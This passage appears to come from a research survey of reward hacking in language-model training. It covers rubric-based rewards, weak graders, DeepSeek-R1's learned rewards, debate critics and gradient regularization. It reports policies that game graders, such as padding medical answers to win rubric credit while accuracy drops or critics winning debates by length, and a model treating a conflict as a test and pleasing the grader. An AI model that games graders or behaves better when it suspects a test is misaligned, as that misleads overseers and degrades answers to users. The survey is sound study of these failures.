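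Some of the fall could also be an artifact of testing. Apollo Research, in *Scheming research*, asks whether frontier models are becoming aligned or just getting better at doing what they believe their grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the user and the scoring process as a test, then submitted the code the user would prefer. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents models from learning them in advance, but a capable model might still recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

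## Do rubric rewards behave like checks or like learned reward models?

Many tasks have no answer key or test suite. A good answer to a medical question, for example, must be accurate, complete and clear, and no program can confirm all of that. A rubric splits the judgment into small yes/no criteria. Each criterion resembles a check, but a language model decides whether the response meets it.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

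For each prompt, a person or (more often) a language model writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight w. The grader reads a response and sets c to 1 for each criterion the response meets and to 0 for the others. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria there are.

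The rubric below is an invented example for the prompt "How do I remove a tick?" Response A explains only how to remove the tick. Response B is a long guide to tick bites that never explains removal.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to grip the tick close to the skin and pull steadily | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Says to clean the bite afterwards | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Says to see a doctor if a rash or fever develops | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
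| Suggests writing down the date of the bite | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids recommending heat or petroleum jelly | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Response B earns the higher reward without answering the question, even though the grader has made no mistake. If the reference policy wrote both responses equally often, the ideal KL-penalized policy would write B seven times as often as A at β = 0.1, and about 280 million times as often at β = 0.01. But the developer can see the cause, and raising the first weight to 2.0 would put A ahead.

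### The case for rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) recommends rubrics partly because people can inspect them in this way. Learned reward models need many comparisons and give a single score without reasons, whereas a rubric states what it rewards. The paper calls rubrics a middle ground between a pass/fail check and a preference ranking, and notes that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion. That equivalence is exact only if something as reliable as a program decides whether the criterion is met.

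"Rubrics as Rewards" trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a grader that rated each response from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%.

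GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench responses, so some of the larger gain could come from the policy learning what this grader accepts. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but more reliable, because that test has an answer key. The best version gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum. This loses some of the transparency that made rubrics attractive.

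The source of the criteria mattered too. In another HealthBench experiment, rubrics written by a language model led to a score of 35.9% when the model had a reference answer and 32.0% when it didn't. Rubrics written by people led to 34.8%, so the model did about as well as they did when it had a good reference answer.

### Credit for criteria that responses don't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier *Rubrics as Rewards*, studies how policies exploit such rewards. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and others used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, with everything else the same, including a KL penalty with β = 0.01. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded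 the same responses with the same rubrics.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had started to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. If the grader starts to credit criteria worth 10 points and all three judges reject criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%.

| Grader in training | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
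|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures are lower bounds in one respect, because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if the panel is unanimous. They also cover only new credits, so they don't mean that 65% of the final reward was undeserved. Part of the rise might not reflect more exploitation, because once the policy stops improving, fewer of the new credits are genuine, and the rate of wrong credits goes up even if the grader makes as many mistakes as before.

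Scores on HealthBench make it harder to dismiss the rise in exploitation as an artifact. With the weak grader, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation under the weak grader, so the problem isn't limited to small policies. However, each setting had only one training run.

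Medical and science experts also labeled a separate set of responses. The strong grader matched their labels about as well as the individual panel judges did, so some of its disagreements with the panel may be the panel's errors. The weak grader's agreement with the experts was only four to six points lower than the strong grader's on a 100-point scale, but its exploitation rate was two to four times as high. A small difference in accuracy on ordinary responses can therefore lead to a large difference in exploitation during training.

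Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. The tick rubric can illustrate each:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The response says to pull steadily but leaves out gripping the tick close to the skin, and the grader gives full credit.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The response mentions that ticks can cause a rash, and the grader infers the advice to see a doctor.
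- **Loose matching (29%).** The response discusses hygiene in general, and the grader counts this as telling the reader to clean the bite.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have triggered more of the existing types rather than finding new ones. Since these types affect criteria on every prompt, they resemble the shared errors that spread in the multiplication experiments more than the separate errors that died out.

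In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that met it but keep the general remarks. As graders, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. With general remarks deleted instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference to the verdict, at least on responses written by a policy that had trained against such a grader.

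The result can be a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured for learned reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score it on difficult HealthBench prompts. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. If the grader were only too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would still rise together.

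### A way to tell when to stop

Asking three frontier models to judge every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten responses per prompt. They compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these responses with the rubric in view, then repeat the calculation with the rubric hidden. The self-internalization gap is

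(log-probability without the rubric) − (log-probability with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write what it would have written if it had seen the rubric.

The responses written with the rubric in view are a useful target because they score much higher on the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak grader never raised the model's score above 0.38 when it couldn't see the rubric.

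Within each run, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak grader's reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it was no use for deciding when to stop. But choosing a better stopping point made little difference in these medical runs. Across three policy sizes, stopping when the training reward peaked lost between 0.45% and 1.81% in panel reward, and stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13%. The gap would be more useful in runs that collapse as badly as the science run by Yang and colleagues.

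### Which biases a policy finds first

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known bias at a time. Their reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second grader detected a feature such as self-praise or a phrase wishing the user well. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction-following and medical tasks, testing four biases separately on each, and hacking appeared in six of the eight settings.

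The table gives the step at which hacking began. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | A fixed format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
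| Instruction following | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| Medicine | Good wishes | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Medicine | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |

On both tasks, the policy found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good responses. This is probably because training for quality also made the feature more common, which gave the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Egashira and colleagues found something similar with arithmetic, where what happened to a rewarded phrase depended on the quality of the responses that contained it. Six runs are too few to establish a precise relationship, but the order in which the policy found the biases stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

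A bias can do harm even if its effect starts late. On the medical task, training without a bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1, though the run would have looked fine if it had stopped at step 400.

In the two settings without hacking, the rewarded feature was rare for the task, and it might still have emerged with longer training. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began. Its best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs.

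### When a better grader isn't enough

A perfect grader would remove all of these errors, but a rubric can still reward the wrong response, as the tick example shows. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem in their medical run with the strong grader. They had the same three frontier models judge the trained model against the original with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

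The judges also rated five qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric, and gave an overall score:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training had nearly tripled the length of the responses, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The strong grader helped, since the overall score fell about twice as far with the weak one. But the self-internalization gap didn't reveal the decline, because it measures progress toward the rubric's criteria. HealthBench also scores responses against rubrics, so the improvement there is less reassuring.

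The verdicts without the rubric aren't neutral either. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. With different instructions, they might have preferred the original model by a smaller margin. No doctors compared the two sets of responses. Even so, the drop in factual correctness is a real loss under almost any view of what a medical answer is for.

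Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the rubrics is the cause. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that the trained model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

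The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include but not every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The response gets full marks because the rubric checks only the city's name. Adding criteria that warn about likely mistakes doesn't necessarily help. Gunjal and colleagues got a HealthBench score of 37.2% both with and without them, perhaps because a language model is poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

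The evidence for this cause is correlational. For a given prompt, responses that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more incorrect claims. But the proportion of incorrect claims was no higher, so the extra errors may come from the extra length. A proper test would require training on rubrics with a different balance of criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work.

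### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same reversal but attributes much of it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics without a KL penalty. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians wrote to test whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient. Given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

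In a weighted sum, easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one, as in Response B to the tick question. The researchers measured this incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

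They then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how they combined them. When a group of criteria counted only if the response met all of them, the model lost about a third less on the physicians' criteria during training. When the grader rated the whole list at once, the model lost nearly 40% less. Making the answers 42% shorter had almost no effect, so length alone isn't the problem. A stronger KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

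This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because only one thing changed. But it leaves more than half of the loss unexplained, and missing criteria could account for some of that. The two explanations can work together. If a rubric has no criterion against padding, adding text doesn't lower the score, and if the criteria are summed, the points gained from the added text can offset a serious omission.

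The reversal also doesn't occur in every domain. In writing and dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the original model in 1% of comparisons and another in 90%, so removing the rubric doesn't make a language model's verdict reliable.

### Errors among the best responses

A rubric can also fail by giving two responses the same score when one is clearly better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that accuracy among the best responses matters most, and they show why in a simple model. Suppose the true rewards of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy has the same spread but may put the responses in a different order. At the ideal optimum, the average true reward is

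∫ t(u) · exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1, where t(u) is the true reward of a response whose proxy reward is u. The exponential gives by far the most influence to responses near the top. At β = 0.1, a perfectly accurate proxy leads to an average true reward of 0.90. If the proxy reverses the order of the worst half of responses, the average is still 0.90. If it reverses the best half, the average is 0.60, and it falls toward 0.50 as β shrinks.

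Rubrics are weakest in this region. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and used them to score pairs of responses. The scores matched GPT-4.1's own preference in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model, but in only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. They counted ties as wrong, so 40.3% doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. A tie is also less harmful than a wrong ranking, since it leaves the relative probabilities of the two responses unchanged, as a pass/fail reward would.

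In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. Only one called for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. After the rubric gained a criterion for the scan, among other refinements, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

Refining rubrics on strong and varied responses led to a better policy. In medicine, the policy trained with the refined rubrics beat a reference model on 34.4% of prompts, compared with 21.7% for the original rubrics and 26.8% for a reward model trained on comparisons. With longer training, the policy using the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse. The policy using the refined rubrics also got worse, but much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the winners, which may have inflated the results for the refined rubrics, although scores on HealthBench showed a similar pattern.

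### How far the resemblance to a check goes

Like a test suite, a rubric is written down, so a developer can trace an undeserved point to a criterion and rewrite that criterion. This is much harder with a learned reward model. A rubric reward also can't exceed 1, so it avoids the extreme case in which a tiny change to the policy earns unlimited false reward.

But rubric scores take many values, so rubrics lack the protection that pass/fail rewards have at the ideal optimum. In this respect they behave like learned reward models, even if the grader never makes a mistake.

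A developer could restore the protection by giving a reward only when a response meets every criterion. But the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed average about 26 criteria per prompt, and even the trained model earned only 43% of the available weight, so nearly every response would score 0 and the model would have almost nothing to learn from. As a compromise, a developer could require all the criteria within each small group, but passing one group could still offset failing another.

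The grader's reliability depends on the criteria as well as on the model. A criterion as narrow as the judge's task in the access-rules experiment leaves little room for mistakes, but one like "explains the risks clearly" allows many more of the errors that policies learned to exploit in medicine and science.

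## Which tasks still depend on learned rewards?

Much of what people want from a language model can't be checked against an answer key. A program can't confirm that an explanation suits the person who asked for it, because many explanations would do and readers may disagree about which is best. Judging a research plan is even harder, because its value may not be clear until years after training ends.

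For such tasks, the reward has to come from a trained neural network, such as a reward model that outputs a single number, a language model that rates the whole response, or a grader that works through a rubric. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but the grader is still a learned model and can misjudge unfamiliar text.

### DeepSeek-R1's final stage

DeepSeek's R1 model shows why developers still want learned rewards and why they are wary of them. R1-Zero, trained with rule-based rewards alone, was strong in mathematics but much weaker at writing and open-ended questions. To build R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base model on a few thousand conversational examples, trained it on reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning, and used the result to generate reasoning examples. It then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them unrelated to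 reasoning, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

That last round took 1,700 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* confirms that general prompts and preference-based rewards came in only for the final 400, while rules continued to score mathematics, code and logic. Two learned reward models scored the general prompts:

- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, compared each pair four times in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing responses, so that the reward model would not simply learn to prefer long ones.
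- The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each labeled safe or unsafe. It scores one response at a time and reads the policy's reasoning as well as its answer, whereas the helpfulness model reads only the answer.

So the helpfulness model predicts the preferences of another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The precautions address two known biases, order and length, but any other bias in those preferences could pass into the reward.

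The table compares R1-Zero with R1 just before and just after the final round. In the first two benchmarks, a version of GPT-4 compares the model's answers to open-ended prompts with those of another model. The third tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as to use a particular format.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before the final round | R1 after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
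| ArenaHard (open-ended) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.0 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The final round added 25 and 17 points on the open-ended benchmarks and less than 2 on mathematics and code. This suggests that the model gained something from the learned rewards that it had not gained from rules. The size of the gain is less certain. DeepSeek-V3 compared the training pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the policy trained toward a standard very similar to the one later used to test it. In January 2025 the finished model shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. But we can't tell from those votes how much of its appeal came from the last 400 steps.

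### How DeepSeek limited the damage

DeepSeek kept this phase short because longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* plots an example of reward hacking in which the helpfulness reward rises while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declines.

This differs slightly from the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. They tracked the quality that the proxy was supposed to represent, while DeepSeek's plot tracks programming ability, which the helpfulness model was never meant to judge. DeepSeek blames biases in the reward model, which is plausible, but a policy might also lose some programming ability after many steps on general prompts, even with a perfect reward. The plot doesn't separate these explanations or show whether the answers became more or less helpful.

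Stopping after 400 steps is a form of regularization. It gives the policy less time to exploit errors in the reward but doesn't correct them. It probably restrained the policy more than the KL penalty did, which seems to have been as weak here as in R1-Zero's training. But a step limit is crude. How far a policy moves in 400 steps depends on the learning rate and the prompts, so another developer can't simply copy the number.

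A developer also needs to know when to stop training. On Codeforces, tests reveal the decline. If the policy had instead become more flattering, or more confident about things it didn't know, its programming score might have stayed the same. Checkable tasks can therefore help detect some of the damage a learned reward does, but they are least useful for the qualities that made the learned reward necessary.

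DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion about its own method. It said that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and called large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge. Where it had no reliable reward signal, it relied on supervised examples with human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero, which it trained with rule-based rewards.

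### What later recipes use

Later open recipes also mix checks with learned judgments, including Olmo 3's for general chat and GLM-5's for some reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had done something similar when selecting fine-tuning examples, using DeepSeek-V3 to compare an answer with the reference when rules couldn't check it.

These arrangements require different amounts of judgment from the scoring model. Deciding whether "3 hours" matches "180 minutes" is close to verification. Rating a chat response with no reference is close to what R1's helpfulness reward model did, even if the grader writes out its verdict. A recipe described as using "verifiable rewards" for most of its prompts may still depend on a learned reward for the behavior that users notice most.

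Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression of a closed model's behavior and doesn't establish what rewards OpenAI used in training. But it is compatible with Astra's very low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's test, because writing an answer to please a grader doesn't break a rule or tamper with anything.

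### Rewards drawn from a reference answer

Several methods are meant to extend verifiable rewards to tasks where a good answer exists but a program can't recognize its paraphrases. Two of them, VeriFree and RLPR, measure how probable the reference answer is after the policy has written its reasoning.

The idea follows from ordinary answer matching. Suppose the policy writes reasoning z and then an answer, and earns 1 if the answer is exactly the reference y\*. For a given z, its chance of earning the point is π(y\*|x, z), so the expected reward is

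E[ π(y\*|x, z) ]

with the average running over the policy's reasoning. A developer can compute that probability directly instead of waiting for the policy to produce the right string. The policy then gets useful feedback even when the reference answer is unlikely, since reasoning that raises its probability from 1% to 3% earns more than reasoning that leaves it at 1%. No separate verifier is needed.

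VeriFree uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. RLPR averages the token probabilities instead, so that one unlikely token doesn't ruin the score. As an illustration, take the reference answer "The treaty was signed in 1648" and treat each word as one token:

| What the policy expects | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Every word at 95% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
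| The year at 5%, the rest at 95% | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| "Signed" at 5%, the rest at 95% | 0.04 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the policy gives a wrong year a higher probability than the correct one. In the third, it favors the correct year but gives "concluded" a higher probability than "signed". Each formula scores this harmless paraphrase the same as the factual error. The product penalizes both heavily, and the average penalizes both lightly.

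These methods avoid a learned reward model, but they still depend on the reference answer, its wording and the policy's own probabilities. The product of the token probabilities is the chance of writing the reference exactly. Their average has no such clear meaning, and if the reference answer is long and predictable, the policy could receive most of the reward regardless of the conclusion it reached. Both measures work best for short answers, because the probability of any particular 500-word essay is practically zero, and an equally good essay could share few sentences with the reference.

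Reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR) is aimed at longer texts. It extracts a chain of checkable signals from a good reference text, such as key terms that a response should contain, rather than checking one final answer. The policy can therefore earn partial credit without reproducing the reference. The method relies on these features reflecting the quality of the text. A response could mention every key term but connect them wrongly. Policies trained on medical rubrics similarly earned points for mentioning relevant items while their overall answers got worse. An original response that is better than the reference might also score lower for leaving out the reference's terms.

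### Checklists

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025), a language model writes a list of yes/no requirements for each instruction, and the reward depends on how many the response meets. For example, a request for a polite refusal in under 100 words could become separate items for length, tone and whether the response actually refuses. A program can count the words, but a language model has to judge the other two items.

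A checklist is therefore a rubric built from the instruction, and it still relies on a learned model. The paper's title compares checklists with reward models that give one overall score, and the case for checklists over those models is strong when the task is to follow explicit instructions. Each requirement is in the prompt, so the list is less likely to miss something important, and a policy can't make up for ignoring the word limit by sounding helpful.

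The advantage of checklists probably shrinks when the prompt doesn't state what a good answer needs. In the medical experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a policy trained with a preference reward model beat one trained with first-draft rubrics but lost to one trained with refined rubrics. A model writing a checklist can omit a quality that it would have recognized when comparing two answers side by side. A checklist therefore depends on its writer knowing in advance what matters, and on the grader recognizing it.

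### Judging research

Judging research quality is a hard test of how far such graders can be trusted. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They chose this task because much of the field has no verifiable reward. Some of it involves forecasting the risks of systems that don't exist yet, and detecting deception requires working out what a model believes and intends.

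Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals for the benchmark. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion, barely above chance. It was 68% after discussion, counting only judgments made with strong confidence. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement on these pairs is 77%.

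The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models at general agentic tasks. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, and the best of many models will tend to look better than it is. The researchers' labels also don't establish which proposals would succeed. The 77% comes from only the clearest cases, because the benchmark excludes pairs that people found hard. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that, in *TASTE*, people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable used few tokens and had no web search. More time and better tools might raise both figures.

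If a judge like this were used as a reward and its errors were random, the rule from the experiments with reversed test results would apply. A judge that is right 60% of the time would preserve 20% of the correct update on average, while one that is right 77% of the time would preserve 54%. Learning would be slow but in the right direction. However, the errors may not be random. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one addressed it. A policy trained against such a judge might learn to write proposals that match the question closely but are no more likely to work.

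Models do better on some related tasks. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score on *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI systems' experimental research taste with that of human experts. Mowshowitz suspects that the benchmark measures experimental design more than taste and that leaked material may have inflated the score. Even if the result holds up, designing a good experiment and choosing between proposals may be different skills, so a developer can't assume that a model strong enough to do research can also provide good rewards for it.

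### Training the grader's critics

One way to strengthen a weak grader is to give it help that improves along with the policy. In debate, an approach first proposed in 2018, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides between them. A judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognize it once the attacking model points it out.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the problems' answer keys only to measure hacking and for a comparison run with ordinary answer checking.

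The same policy wrote a solution as the generator and argued against it as the critic. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the generator, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checking | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, but this was a gain of only two points. Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts increasingly disagreed with the answer key. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained about as reliable as before. That stability would be worth more than the two points on a task without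 an answer key, where nobody can see when accuracy peaks.

Part of this stability may come from slower training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the generator on only half of each batch. Both changes restrain the policy, much as early stopping does. But slower training would not obviously produce a higher peak, so the critic probably helped too. When the researchers weakened the judge further, hacking began sooner, but letting the generator reply to the critic compensated for the weaker judge.

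Debate also created a new way to hack. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long attacks and won on almost every prompt, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also cite a similar experiment, led by Wells, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

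Debate's benefit seems to depend on what the critic knows. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on code and logic problems and found that it helped only when the critic was better at recognizing correct answers than the judge working alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference to the verdicts. This seems at odds with the benefit Google DeepMind found from an extra round, but Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts at test time, and rebuttals could still change what a policy learns over many training steps.

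Theory also gives reason for caution about debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that slight noise in the verifier's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately, and that debaters who compete can do worse than debaters who cooperate. If the central finding stated in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) applies widely, a weak model may be the wrong choice of judge, even though debate is intended to help weak judges.

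None of these training results comes from a task like writing or choosing research. A critic can point to the line where a proof goes wrong, but a critic of a research proposal often has only a competing opinion. The judge then has to decide which opinion is better, which is the skill that models lacked on TASTE. Discussion seemed to help the human researchers there, although the improvement from 53% to 68% also reflects the removal of less confident judgments. Some of their disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal, and a critic could correct such mistakes even when nobody can prove which proposal is best.

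## For each kind of reward, does it help more to fix the reward or to restrain the optimizer?

Most studies of reward hacking change only the reward or only the optimizer, for example by improving a verifier or adding a penalty. Finding out which helps more requires changing both on the same models and tasks. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models with a rule-based reward, a language-model judge and a learned reward model. For each reward, they compared no regularization, a KL penalty and gradient regularization, which is borrowed from supervised learning.

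### How gradient regularization works

A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where a learned reward is usually most accurate. Gradient regularization lets the policy move any distance but steers it away from sharp peaks in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that reward hacks often lie on these peaks, where a trivial change to a response, like an extra bracket, makes the score jump. On a broad peak, similar responses get similar scores, as they usually would under the true reward.

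The size of the policy gradient shows how steeply the average reward changes as the policy's parameters change, so the method penalizes that size:

maximize J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating the effect of the second term exactly would be expensive in a large model, so each update estimates it in four steps:

1. The policy writes responses, the reward scores them, and the training code computes the ordinary gradient, g₁.
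2. The code shifts the parameters very slightly in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. A small number ε sets the size of the shift.
3. It computes a second gradient, g₂, at the shifted point, reusing the same responses and scores.
4. It restores the original parameters and updates them using g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁).

In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to g₂. Suppose the reward gets steeper as it rises, with a slope of 10 at the original point and 8 at the shifted one. The update uses 8, which slows the climb. If the reward is leveling off, the slope is larger at the shifted point, so the climb speeds up. Over many updates, this favors broad peaks over narrow ones.

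Computing the extra gradient adds little training time when writing the responses takes most of it. In one set of runs, the policy took 7.4 seconds to write a batch, and gradient regularization lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

The theory behind the method assumes that the true reward changes smoothly, so two nearly identical responses deserve similar scores. A large gap between their proxy scores then means the proxy is wrong about at least one of them. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the more often a policy produces pairs with such gaps, the larger the reward model's error must be, and that flat peaks make these pairs rare. But the proof also assumes that responses vary continuously, like the position of a robot arm, and text doesn't. The smoothness assumption is doubtful in mathematics too, where changing 77 to 78 can make a right answer wrong.

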